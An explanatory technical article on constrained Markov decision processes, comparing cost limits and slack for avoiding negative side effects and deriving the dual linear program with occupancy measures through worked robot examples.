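# Constrained Markov decision processes with cost limits and slack: solving them with the dual linear program

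## Sequential decisions, unmodelled harm and linear programs

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. The decision-maker aims to collect as much reward as possible over time while keeping one or more expected costs under fixed limits. These costs can stand for money, delay, wear or harm. Some planners also set a slack, which is how much reward the decision-maker may give up, compared with the best achievable, to reduce harm. If the planner knows the probabilities involved and the number of possible situations is finite, a linear program finds the best course of action exactly.

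*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot's model includes everything that affects speed, such as the position of the box and the effect of each push, but its designers overlooked what happens to a rug when a box slides over it. The shortest path crosses the rug, so the robot dirties it even though it plans correctly with its model.

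### A limit or a new reward

The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each crossing of the rug. Suppose each move reduces the reward by 1 and the way round the rug takes two extra moves. With a penalty of 1 the robot still crosses, and with a penalty of 3 it goes round. In a room where the detour takes six extra moves, the robot crosses again even with a penalty of 3. That is the right behaviour if the owner thinks avoiding a crossing is worth three moves. But most owners would find it easier to say "no more than one crossing in ten jobs", and no single penalty is equivalent to that limit in every room.

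Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the two quantities may not share a unit (minutes of pushing, the price of cleaning a rug), and that a weighted sum of them takes careful tuning. As a small example, they tried weights between 0.1 and 0.9 for a weighted-sum method they used as a comparison, and kept 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning (where an agent learns by trial and error), explains the problem mathematically for a penalty that is zero until the expected cost passes its limit and then grows smoothly, like the square of the excess. Such a penalty is almost flat just past the limit, so a small violation adds very little to it, and in general only an infinite weight reproduces the limit exactly. Large finite weights make the learning noisier and can make the agent far too cautious.

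Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) warn in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that redesigning the reward of a system that already works may make it worse at its task or introduce new risks, so engineers must test it exhaustively before returning it to service. Representing the harm separately leaves the tested reward unchanged.

Penalties can still be useful. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard result that, under suitable conditions, some penalty weight recovers the constrained optimum, if necessary with a mixture of policies. A designer who states a limit therefore mostly leaves the search for that weight to the solver. People still have to choose the limit, but they seem better placed to choose a limit than a weight. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained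 MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, goes further and suggests that, more often than not, using several objectives is the easiest way to specify the problems we want to solve.

### Markov decision processes

The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities T(s,a,s′) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution b0 over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

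In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) build the box problem this way on a 15 by 15 grid. A state records where the robot and the box are, whether the robot is pushing, and whether the surface is rug or plain floor. A move has a cost of 1 (a reward of −1) and succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot slides into a neighbouring cell. Picking up the box has a cost of 2. The robot can also wrap the box in a protective sheet, at a cost of 5.

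A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. If π(left|s) = 0.7 and π(right|s) = 0.3, the robot goes left from s seven times in ten. If every probability is 0 or 1, the policy is deterministic.

Discounting makes later rewards and costs count for less. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. Discounting also keeps infinite sums finite. For example, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

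The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total of reward from there on:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π].

If the robot never slips and the rewards stop at the goal, a robot that starts three moves from the goal and goes straight there has value −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71. The value of the whole policy, V(π), is the average over the starting states. If the robot starts three moves away half the time and two moves away (value −1.9) the other half, V(π) = −2.305. V* is the highest value that any policy can reach.

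The action value Q(s,a) answers a slightly different question, namely what the total will be if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s,a,s′) V^π(s′).

From the cell three moves from the goal, a sideways step that brings the robot no nearer has Q = −1 + 0.9 × (−2.71) = −3.44, which is 0.73 lower than the −2.71 for a step forward. In an ordinary MDP, the agent can always achieve the best possible return with a deterministic policy, by taking an action with the highest optimal Q in each state. With cost limits, a deterministic policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

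### Harm that the model leaves out

Dirt on the rug is a negative side effect (NSE), an undesired effect of an agent's actions that its model leaves out. Saisubramanian and colleagues collect real cases in their overview. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In Boston, self-driving cars instructed not to hit obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The instruction was good, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward startles the birds, which engineers later added.

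Side effects differ in whether the agent can avoid them, whether anyone can undo them, and how severe they are. Severity matters most for the choice of method. The 2022 box-pushing work covers harm that is undesirable but not catastrophic, and it gives the task priority over avoiding that harm. For example, the owner of the rug might well accept some dirt if the clean route took ten times as long. For safety-critical failures, the overview suggests redesigning the model and testing it thoroughly before redeployment, even if that means taking the system out of service.

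The difficulty of the planning problem also depends on whether harm is Markovian, meaning the current state and action determine it, or non-Markovian, meaning it depends on the history. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate both with a self-driving car that saves time by driving fast through puddles. If every fast pass through a puddle counts as harm, the harm is Markovian because the car's position and speed determine it. A planner can then attach a cost c(s,a) to that state and action, just as it attaches a reward.

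Suppose people tolerate an occasional splash and object only to frequent ones. In the experiments, the harm is mild if the car drives fast through puddles, with no pedestrians about, for more than a quarter of its route. Driving through the same puddle at the same speed can then be harmless on one trip and push the car over the threshold on another. No function c(s,a) can assign the two cases different values, because s and a are identical in both. The planner also cannot always split a penalty for the whole trip into a sum of per-step penalties.

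Whether a harm is non-Markovian therefore depends on the choice of state. If the state includes a splash counter, a rule such as "no more than three splashes" becomes Markovian again. But a counter that runs from 0 to 20 multiplies the number of states by 21, and several kinds of harm may each need their own counter. The designer must also know what to count, and people often discover side effects only after deployment. Srivastava and colleagues instead sort complete trajectories (all the states and actions in one run, in order) into categories such as none, mild and severe, and learn the sorting rule from examples.

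They assume that the planner is given the transition probabilities and the reward, and that the state contains every feature the primary task needs. Only the harm has to come from data. These assumptions make the planner's problem much easier than that of a reinforcement learner in an unfamiliar environment, and they allow an exact solution by linear programming.

### Linear programs and their duals

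A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Squares and products of unknowns may not appear. Suppose the robot works for an hour and makes x deliveries over the rug, at 3 minutes each, and y deliveries round it, at 5 minutes each. The owner tolerates five crossings an hour. The most productive plan solves

maximise x + y
subject to 3x + 5y ≤ 60, x ≤ 5, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

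The first line is the objective. The pairs (x, y) that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible region, a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0), (5, 9) and (0, 12). The corners yield 0, 5, 14 and 12 deliveries, so the best plan is five trips over the rug and nine round it. Checking the corners is enough because all plans with the same total lie on a straight line, and if you slide that line outwards, the last place it touches the region is a corner or an entire edge with a corner at each end. If the owner also demands at least 15 deliveries, no pair satisfies all the constraints and the program is infeasible. The planner then knows that somebody has to relax a demand.

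Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that assigns a value to each constraint of the first. Let a minute be worth u deliveries and a permitted rug crossing v. These values must be high enough that no delivery is worth more than the resources it uses, which requires 3u + v ≥ 1 for a trip over the rug and 5u ≥ 1 for a trip round it. Any non-negative u and v that satisfy both inequalities give an upper bound of 60u + 5v on the hour's deliveries, and the dual minimises this bound. The minimum is at u = 0.2 and v = 0.4, where the bound is 12 + 2 = 14, exactly what the robot can achieve. The optimal values of the two programs are equal whenever the first has an optimal solution. A sixth permitted crossing would raise the average output by v, from 14 to 14.4 deliveries an hour.

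An ordinary MDP can be solved with a linear program whose unknowns are the state values V(s). It can also be solved with the dual of that program, whose unknowns are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Limiting the expected cost adds only one linear constraint to the dual.

In planning with side effects, slack is a loss of reward that the user agrees to in advance. It differs from the "slack variable" in linear programming textbooks, which is the unused part of a constraint, such as the five permitted crossings left over in the plan (0, 12).

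### From inventory control to learned limits

The link between sequential decisions and linear programs came from inventory control, in which a firm must decide how much to order given its present stock. Manne (1960), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, showed how to optimise such a problem with a linear program. He thought the method might be an efficient alternative to dynamic programming, the usual approach, which computes values recursively. Manne's criterion was average cost. D'Epenoux treated the discounted case in a French paper the same year, which reached a wider readership as *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* (1963).

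Researchers began studying constraints within a decade. In *Derman's book as inspiration*, Kallenberg (2012), who helped develop the theory, traces this work to a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes. A typical problem was to minimise the total cost of an inventory while keeping shortages below a given number. Derman showed that for a well-behaved class of problems with average rewards, some optimal policy stays fixed over time. Kallenberg and his supervisor Arie Hordijk then worked out the general case, in which the best policy may have to change with time. Discounted problems always have an optimal policy that stays fixed, provided that some policy meets the limits.

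Machine learning researchers mostly date the subject from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and Kushwaha and colleagues credit him with introducing the framework. According to Kallenberg, the central ideas are nearly thirty years older than the book. Altman gave them a unified treatment, and the CMDP has since become the most common way to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning.

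Slack comes from a separate line of work on ranked objectives. Mitten and Sobel studied such rankings in the 1970s, and Mouaddib applied a strict ranking to MDPs in 2004. Under a strict ranking, the second objective only breaks ties in the first. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, relaxed this by letting the first objective fall slightly short of its optimum to improve the second. Their example was a car that can drive itself only on some roads. An alert driver might accept a slightly longer trip to do less of the driving by hand. Wray and colleagues briefly noted that CMDPs can also express slack and may be the more general model, but they preferred their own because it needed less computation.

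Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used the ranked model for side effects, with a penalty that the agent learns from feedback. In 2023 Srivastava and colleagues, including Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, returned to the CMDP. Their method, controller-assisted safe planning (CASP), combines a learned predictor of harm, a limit on each category of harm and a slack on the task in one linear program.

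## Three problems that cost limits and slack can define

A planner who cares about both a task and a harm can pose three different problems: maximise the task reward with a limit on the harm, minimise the harm with a limit on the loss of reward, or maximise the reward with limits on both. The same numbers can lead to different behaviour in each.

Let V(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π, as before, and V_c(π) its expected discounted cost. Problem A is the standard CMDP, in the form that *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes as its starting point:

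maximise V(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d.

Suppose the robot chooses one route per job. The rug route gives a reward of 10 and leaves one stain, while the detour gives 6 and leaves none. If the robot takes the rug route with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected number of stains is p. Ignoring stains, the highest expected reward is V* = 10, at p = 1. With a limit of 0.4 expected stains per job, the solution to A is p = 0.4, which gives an expected reward of 7.6, or 2.4 below V*.

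Problem B swaps the roles:

minimise V_c(π) subject to V* − V(π) ≤ ζ.

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) used this form for side effects in a lexicographic MDP (LMDP), which ranks objectives by priority. The paper's solver divides the slack among the states, but the statement above applies it once to the whole task. With a slack of 2, the robot needs a reward of at least 8, so it must cross the rug at least half the time. The least harmful choice is p = 0.5.

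Problem C is the one that Srivastava and colleagues set for CASP. It maximises the reward, as A does, and restricts both quantities:

maximise V(π)
subject to V* − V(π) ≤ ζ
and Σ_t γ^t Pr(E_t = c; π) ≤ α_c for every category of harm c.

Here E_t is the category of harm recorded at step t, so the last line limits how often each kind of harm occurs, with later occurrences discounted. One category is "no harm", and the user has to leave its limit loose so that the program doesn't restrict harmless runs.

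With a limit of 0.4 and a slack of 2, problem C has no solution, because the limit requires p ≤ 0.4 and the slack requires p ≥ 0.5. Raising the slack to 3 lowers the second requirement to p ≥ 0.25, and the best choice is then p = 0.4, which remains the best choice with a slack of 100.

| Problem | Limit on stains | Slack | p | Expected reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | none set | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
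| B | none set | 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 0.4 | 2 | no solution | – | – |
| C | 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 100 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |

### Why the slack in C never changes the best policy

The pattern in the last two rows holds beyond this example. Let W(d) be the optimal value of A, the highest reward that any policy within the cost limits can reach.

If W(d) is less than V* − ζ, no policy within the cost limits earns enough to satisfy the slack, so C has no solution. Otherwise, A and C have exactly the same solutions. Every solution of A earns W(d), which satisfies the slack, so it is allowed in C. Every policy allowed in C is also allowed in A, so none can earn more than W(d). Any solution of C must therefore earn exactly W(d), which means it also solves A.

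The slack in C therefore determines whether a solution exists, but not which solution is best. The smallest slack that works is V* − W(d), which is 10 − 7.6 = 2.4 in the example. The same argument applies to any maximisation problem, because a lower bound on the objective either leaves the optimal solutions unchanged or makes the problem infeasible. It therefore holds for any number of harm categories, and also if the planner allows only deterministic policies. If several policies tie for the best value, a solver may return a different one when ζ changes.

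This conflicts with part of Srivastava and colleagues' description of their method. They write that the user sets ζ and α_c to balance the task against the side effects, but in their formulation only α_c affects that balance. They also call the resulting policy "NSE-minimizging". This is correct when every harm limit is zero, as in their main experiments, because every policy that meets the limits then causes no predicted harm. With a limit of 0.4, the program's solution reaches the limit whenever harm helps the task. Their box-pushing results fit this argument, since a slack of 15% gave no solution and slacks of 20% and 25% both gave zero harm.

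The slack can still serve as a warning. If the only clean route takes ten times as long, A sends the robot that way with no warning, while C returns no policy and somebody has to decide what to do. But a planner can get a more informative warning by solving A and subtracting its optimal value from V*. In the example, solving C with a slack of 2 shows only that the problem is infeasible, which could also mean that no policy meets the harm limit. Solving A shows that the limit can be met, but that doing so reduces the value by 2.4, more than the 2 that the user allowed.

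If a designer wants both numbers to shape the plan, the objective has to be a third quantity. For example, a planner could minimise mild harm while limiting severe harm and allowing some slack on the task. In a related arrangement from Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022), a person rearranges the room to protect it from the robot. The robot's slack is how much worse its route may become in the new layout, and a separate threshold sets how much harm the person tolerates. The person picks a change by the harm it prevents minus its cost. Slack determines which layouts are acceptable, but the choice among them does not depend on the robot's own reward. In simulated driving, the researchers varied the slack from 0 to 25% of the optimal task value and the threshold from 0 to 25% of the original harm penalty. Raising the slack reduced harm the most.

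### One trade-off curve for A and B

A and B had different solutions above, but both solutions come from the same set of compromises, the Pareto optimal policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on reward or cost without doing worse on the other. The rewards and costs of all Pareto optimal policies form the trade-off curve. In the example, the curve is a straight line from 6 reward and no stains to 10 reward and one stain.

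A and B trace the same curve. Suppose a policy solves A with limit d at the lowest cost of any solution, and let ζ be the reward it gives up. This policy also solves B with slack ζ, because any policy that met that slack at a lower cost would earn at least as much reward and stay within d, so it would have been the better choice in A. Conversely, suppose a policy solves B with the highest reward of any solution. It also solves A with its own cost as the limit, because a policy with more reward and no more cost would have been the better choice in B.

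In the example, a limit of d corresponds to a slack of 4(1 − d), so the limit of 0.4 matches a slack of 2.4, and the slack of 2 matches a limit of 0.5. A and B gave different results only because the limit of 0.4 and the slack of 2 are different points on the line.

In multiobjective optimisation, this is called the ε-constraint method, which *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) traces to Haimes and colleagues in 1971. According to the paper, a solution is Pareto optimal if and only if, whichever objective is the main one, the solution is optimal when the bounds on the others are set at its own values. The policy p = 0.4 meets this condition because it maximises reward among policies with at most 0.4 stains and minimises stains among policies with a reward of at least 7.6.

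The tie-breaking matters. Suppose a second route over the rug also gives 10 but leaves two stains. With a limit of two stains, both rug routes solve A, although the second is plainly worse. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that, without tie-breaking, the method guarantees that no alternative is strictly better on every objective at once. The paper also notes that a bound below the lowest achievable value leaves no solution, and a bound above the highest value has no effect.

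The straight line depends on the robot being free to randomise. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out that the curve is always convex when policies may randomise, but can have inward dents when policies must be deterministic, as designers often prefer for safety or accountability. If the robot must always choose the same route, only the two ends of the line remain. Under A with a limit of 0.4, the robot then always picks the detour, and under B with a slack of 2, it always picks the rug.

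### Feasibility and waste

Problem B always has a solution, because the policy that is best for the task loses no reward and so satisfies any slack of zero or more. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) prove the corresponding result for undiscounted tasks that end at a goal in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*. They assume that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, and that any policy that might never reach it has infinite primary cost. They count the guaranteed solution as an advantage of slack over cost limits, which can leave no solution if they are too tight.

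Their method for B first solves the task alone. It then adds the slack to the lowest possible task cost and minimises the secondary cost, with that sum as the limit on task cost. B is therefore also a CMDP, but it limits the task cost where A limits the harm. The practical difference is that in B the planner has to solve the task first to find the limit.

B's weakness is that it will use all the slack for any reduction in harm, however small. Suppose the robot has no detour, only a path along the edge of the rug that gives a reward of 8 and leaves a stain in 99 jobs out of 100. With a slack of 2, B takes the edge every time and gives up a fifth of the reward to prevent one stain in a hundred jobs. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge the problem with their own example, in which an agent has an expected penalty of 3 with a slack of a quarter of the optimal value and avoids all harm with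 a slack of half. Users may well not want to give up another quarter of the task's value to remove that penalty, but a planner with the larger slack will do it.

A has the opposite fault. If the detour gave 9.99 instead of 6, a robot with a limit of 0.4 would still cross the rug in 40% of its jobs, to gain an average of 0.004 in reward. C shares this fault because it has the same solutions. In A and C, a user can reduce harm only by lowering the limit, however much task reward they are willing to give up.

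### Which side comes first

Problem A puts the harm limit ahead of the task. If the detour gave −50, the robot under A with a limit of 0.4 would still take it in 60% of jobs, for an average reward of −26. Problem B puts the task ahead of the harm. If the rug route endangered a person instead of a rug, the robot under B with a slack of 2 would still take it in half of all jobs, because that is the least harm the slack permits. Problem C enforces both the harm limit and the slack, and the planner returns nothing if they conflict.

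Saisubramanian and colleagues say in their overview that the ranked approach with slack does not suit safety-critical harm because it puts the assigned task first. They add in their 2022 paper that in such cases the agent would be expected to put reducing harm above performing the task, so the ranking might have to change.

The ranking is easy to reverse. Wray and colleagues mention safety first and cost second as a natural ranking, but they find a strict version too rigid because it forbids taking even a minimal risk for a large saving. To relax it with slack on safety, the planner finds the lowest achievable harm, adds a margin, and maximises reward while keeping harm within that total. This is problem A with a limit that at least one policy can always meet. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) explicitly defines the lowest-cost policy, which is a useful check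 on any limit because if that policy exceeds it, every other policy does too.

The ranking can also depend on the situation. For Wray and colleagues' semi-autonomous car, travel time comes first only while the driver is alert. When the driver is tired, using roads that the car can drive itself comes first, with no slack.

Even when harm comes first, the limit can be applied more or less strictly. For an agent that must learn the transition probabilities from experience, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* distinguishes relaxed feasibility, where the final policy may exceed the limit by a small margin, from strict feasibility, where it may not exceed the limit at all. Both guarantees hold only with high probability. Even if a planner knows the transition probabilities, a limit on expected cost does little to bound the cost of the worst single run.

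### Choosing the slack

Slack has the same unit as the task reward. If each move has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, a slack of 2 allows two extra moves. With γ = 0.95, as in the feedback experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, two extra moves at the end of a 20-move route have a discounted cost of only 0.95²⁰ + 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.70. A user who enters "2" intending to allow two extra moves therefore allows a considerably longer detour.

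Srivastava and colleagues give the slack in their main experiments as a percentage of the optimal task value. That is easy to understand when the value is a cost that counts up from zero, as theirs is, but a percentage of a reward depends on where the designer puts zero. In the one-choice example, a slack of 20% of V* is 2. If the designer adds 90 points for finishing the job by either route, the difference between the routes stays the same, but V* becomes 100 and the slack becomes 20, so B takes the detour every time.

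A fixed minimum reward can be stated without computing V*. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a higher-ranked objective as satisfied once its value reaches a set threshold. In the example, a threshold of 8 is equivalent to a slack of 2. But if someone blocks the shortest path and V* falls to 7, no policy can achieve a reward of 8, whereas a slack of 2 requires only 5.

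Saisubramanian and colleagues also offer an algorithm that computes a slack for users who want no harm at all:

1. Solve the task as usual and record its value V*.
2. Disable every action that causes harm, in each state where it does so.
3. Solve the task again with the remaining actions. If the agent can no longer complete it, return an infinite slack.
4. Otherwise return the difference between the two values.

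In the example the values are 10 and 6, so the slack is 4, and B with a slack of 4 gives p = 0. This slack is large enough because the second plan causes no harm and loses exactly this difference. No smaller slack would work, because any other harmless policy also uses only the remaining actions, so it earns no more than the second plan and loses at least as much. Saisubramanian and colleagues present the same reasoning as a proof by contradiction.

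The result holds only if the planner knows which actions cause harm and solves both versions of the task exactly. In the researchers' setting, the planner first has to learn which actions are harmful. The result also assumes that a single state and action determine the harm. The car, however, is allowed to splash through a quarter of its route. Disabling every fast pass through a puddle would prevent harm, but the computed slack could be larger than necessary. If harm is unavoidable, as when rug covers the whole floor, the computed slack is infinite and therefore not usable as a limit. In that case the researchers set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost, because the algorithm's answers for avoidable harm had typically fallen within that range.

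The algorithm computes V* − W(0), the slack needed to reduce harm to zero, which is one end of the trade-off curve. For any other harm limit d, the slack needed is V* − W(d). A user unwilling to accept a loss in value of 4 to eliminate harm may accept a loss of 2.4 for a limit of 0.4. When Saisubramanian and colleagues ran their planner with between 40% and 100% of the computed slack, the harm penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, and the average task cost changed only slightly. Using the full slack seems to have been worthwhile in those problems.

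They concede that choosing the right slack is hard because it requires a deep understanding of the trade-off, and suggest showing users the solutions for a range of slack values. Röpke and colleagues give a systematic way to compute such a range of solutions. Their algorithm repeatedly uses a solver to look for a policy that beats a chosen combination of values on every objective. If the solver finds one, the algorithm discards all the combinations that this policy matches or beats, and those that would beat it outright. If the solver fails, the algorithm discards everything better than the chosen combination. It stops when every policy it might have missed is within a set tolerance of one it has found. The worst-case number of steps grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so the algorithm best suits tasks with one or two kinds of harm.

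A user who can see a curve can choose a point on it directly, and it then makes little difference whether the planner enters that point as a limit or as a slack.

### Other meanings of "slack"

The user chooses the allowed loss ζ before planning, whereas the slack variable of linear programming, the unused part of a constraint, is computed as part of the solution. In problem C with a limit of 0.4, the robot loses 2.4, so the slack variable of the reward constraint is 0.6 when ζ = 3 and 97.6 when ζ = 100. The two are easy to confuse because Wray et al. and Saisubramanian et al. call their allowed losses "slack variables".

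A constraint's multiplier is how much the optimum improves per unit of loosening. Complementary slackness is the theorem that this multiplier is zero if the constraint has anything left over at the optimum. In the example with ζ = 3, the reward constraint has 0.6 left over, so more slack would not improve the optimum. The stain limit has nothing left over, and its multiplier is 4 because each further stain permitted per job, up to one, would add 4 to the reward. This also shows that in C only the harm limit restricts the optimum.

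Recent papers on CMDPs use "slack" and the letter ζ in other ways. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses standard slack variables, whose best values follow from the current policy and multipliers. In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), slack is a margin on the constraint that absorbs estimation error, and the reward guarantee does not need it. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) adds a "slackness coefficient" ζ to the cost before comparing it with the limit, so a larger ζ tightens the limit, whereas in CASP it loosens the reward requirement.

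*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses ζ for the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint. This margin is a property of the problem, not a chosen tolerance. In the paper's bound, halving it roughly quadruples the number of samples a learner needs to meet the constraint strictly.

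## Occupancy measures and the dual linear program

Problems A, B and C all restrict a policy's expected totals. Those totals were easy to write down when each job involved only one choice. When an agent chooses repeatedly, each choice also affects which states it reaches later and how often, so every total depends on all the choices. Linear programming handles this by first solving for how often the agent takes each action in each state, then working out the policy from those frequencies.

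A two-state example shows every step. A delivery robot is either Ready or in Repair. In Ready, it can work fast for a reward of 10 or carefully for a reward of 6. Careful work leaves it Ready, while fast work sends it to Repair with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it Ready. In Repair, it earns nothing, incurs a cost of 1 for the technician, and returns to Ready at the next step. The robot starts in Ready, the discount factor is 0.9, and the owner wants an expected discounted repair cost of at most 1.8.

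### From state values to visit counts

Without the limit, this is an ordinary MDP. The optimal value of a state is the largest of its optimal action values Q(s,a). "The largest of" is not linear. But a number is at least as large as the largest of several others if it is at least as large as each one, and that gives a linear inequality for every action:

minimise Σ_s b0(s) V(s)
subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s,a,s′) V(s′) for every s and a.

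*Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter of lecture notes on dynamic programming, explains why this works, using costs instead of rewards. Suppose the numbers V satisfy all the inequalities, and we replace each V(s) with the largest right-hand side for that state. None of the numbers increases, so the right-hand sides cannot increase, and the new numbers still satisfy the inequalities. Repeating the replacement converges to the optimal values, so the original numbers were at least as large as the optimal ones in every state. The optimal values also satisfy the inequalities, so they are the smallest numbers that do.

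For the robot, the program minimises V(Ready) subject to three inequalities:

V(Ready) ≥ 10 + 0.45 V(Ready) + 0.45 V(Repair) (fast)
V(Ready) ≥ 6 + 0.9 V(Ready) (careful)
V(Repair) ≥ 0.9 V(Ready) (repair).

The second inequality gives V(Ready) ≥ 60. Substituting the third into the first gives 0.145 V(Ready) ≥ 10, or V(Ready) ≥ 68.97, which is the stronger requirement. So V* = 68.97, and the robot reaches it by always working fast.

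The repair limit does not fit naturally into this program because the program's unknowns are total rewards, and none of them measures how often the robot breaks down. The dual program has unknowns that measure this.

To form the dual, give each inequality a non-negative weight y(s,a), multiply through and add everything up. After moving all the V terms to the left and collecting them state by state, the result is

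Σ_{s′} V(s′) [Σ_a y(s′,a) − γ Σ_{s,a} T(s,a,s′) y(s,a)] ≥ Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) y(s,a).

If the bracket equals b0(s′) for every state, the left-hand side is the objective of the value program, and the right-hand side is a lower bound on it. (The bracket has to match b0 exactly because the values V may be positive or negative.) The dual program searches for the highest such bound:

maximise Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) y(s,a)
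subject to Σ_a y(s′,a) = b0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} T(s,a,s′) y(s,a) for every s′,
y(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

In the example, the best weights are 6.897 for the "fast" inequality, 0 for "careful" and 3.103 for "repair". With these weights, the V(Repair) terms cancel and the sum is V(Ready) ≥ 68.97, which proves that the value program cannot go below 68.97.

With n states and m actions in each, the value program has n unknowns and nm inequalities, while the dual has nm unknowns and n equations. *Linear programming formulation*, a set of course notes updated in March 2026, concludes that the dual is generally more efficient to solve. *Linear Programming Methods* makes a weaker claim, because the dual has fewer constraints but more unknowns. For a constrained problem, the better reason to prefer the dual is that a cost limit is easy to add.

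### The flow equations as bookkeeping

The weights y(s,a) began as multipliers for inequalities, but they also have a concrete meaning. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

y^π(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a; π),

the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. If discounted counts seem odd, imagine that after every step the robot retires for good with probability 0.1. Then y(s,a) is simply the expected number of times it takes the action before retiring. The robot takes one action at every step, so all the entries together add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

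The equations in the dual program, called flow equations, balance the visits to each state. The left-hand side counts the actions taken in s′, one per visit. The right-hand side counts the same visits by how they begin, with the agent either starting in s′ or arriving from some state s after action a. Each arrival carries an extra factor γ because it happens one step later than the action that caused it.

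Let f be the discounted number of fast jobs, c the number of careful jobs and w the number of steps in Repair. The robot's two flow equations are

f + c = 1 + 0.9 (0.5f + c + w) for Ready,
w = 0.9 × 0.5f = 0.45f for Repair.

Substituting the second into the first leaves

0.145f + 0.1c = 1.

Multiplying this by 10 gives 1.45f + c = 10. The robot has ten discounted steps in total. A careful job takes one, and a fast job takes 1.45 because it adds an expected 0.45 of a discounted step in Repair. If the robot always works carefully, it completes 10 jobs, and if it always works fast, it completes 6.90 and is in Repair for the other 3.10 steps.

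### Why the equations capture every policy and nothing else

The dual program is useful for planning only if its solutions correspond to policies. This needs a proof in two directions.

The first direction is that the occupancy measure of every policy satisfies the flow equations. Split the visits to s′ into those at time 0 and those later. The visits at time 0 contribute b0(s′). For a visit at time t + 1, the agent must have been in some state s at time t, taken some action a and moved to s′, so

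Pr(s_{t+1} = s′) = Σ_{s,a} T(s,a,s′) Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Multiplying by γ^{t+1} and summing over all t gives the contribution of the later visits, γ Σ_{s,a} T(s,a,s′) y^π(s,a). The two contributions sum to the right-hand side of the flow equation. This argument does not depend on how the policy chose its actions, so it also covers policies that use the whole history.

In the other direction, suppose somebody hands us non-negative numbers y(s,a) that satisfy the flow equations. Write y(s) for Σ_a y(s,a), and define a policy by

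π(a|s) = y(s,a) / y(s).

The claim is that this policy's occupancy measure is the y we started from. Since y(s,a) = y(s) π(a|s), the flow equations become

y(s′) = b0(s′) + γ Σ_s y(s) P_π(s,s′),

where P_π(s,s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step under π. By the first direction, the true visit counts of π satisfy the same equations. It remains to show that the equations have only one solution. If they had two, the difference z between them would satisfy z(s′) = γ Σ_s z(s) P_π(s,s′). The probabilities of leaving any state add up to 1, so the absolute values of z would add up to at most γ times themselves. With γ below 1, that is possible only if z is zero everywhere. So y(s) is the true visit count of every state, and multiplying by π(a|s) shows that y(s,a) is the true count of every action.

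*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the two directions together to show that memory brings no advantage. For any policy, however complicated, dividing the occupancy of each state-action pair by the occupancy of its state gives a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same expected totals.

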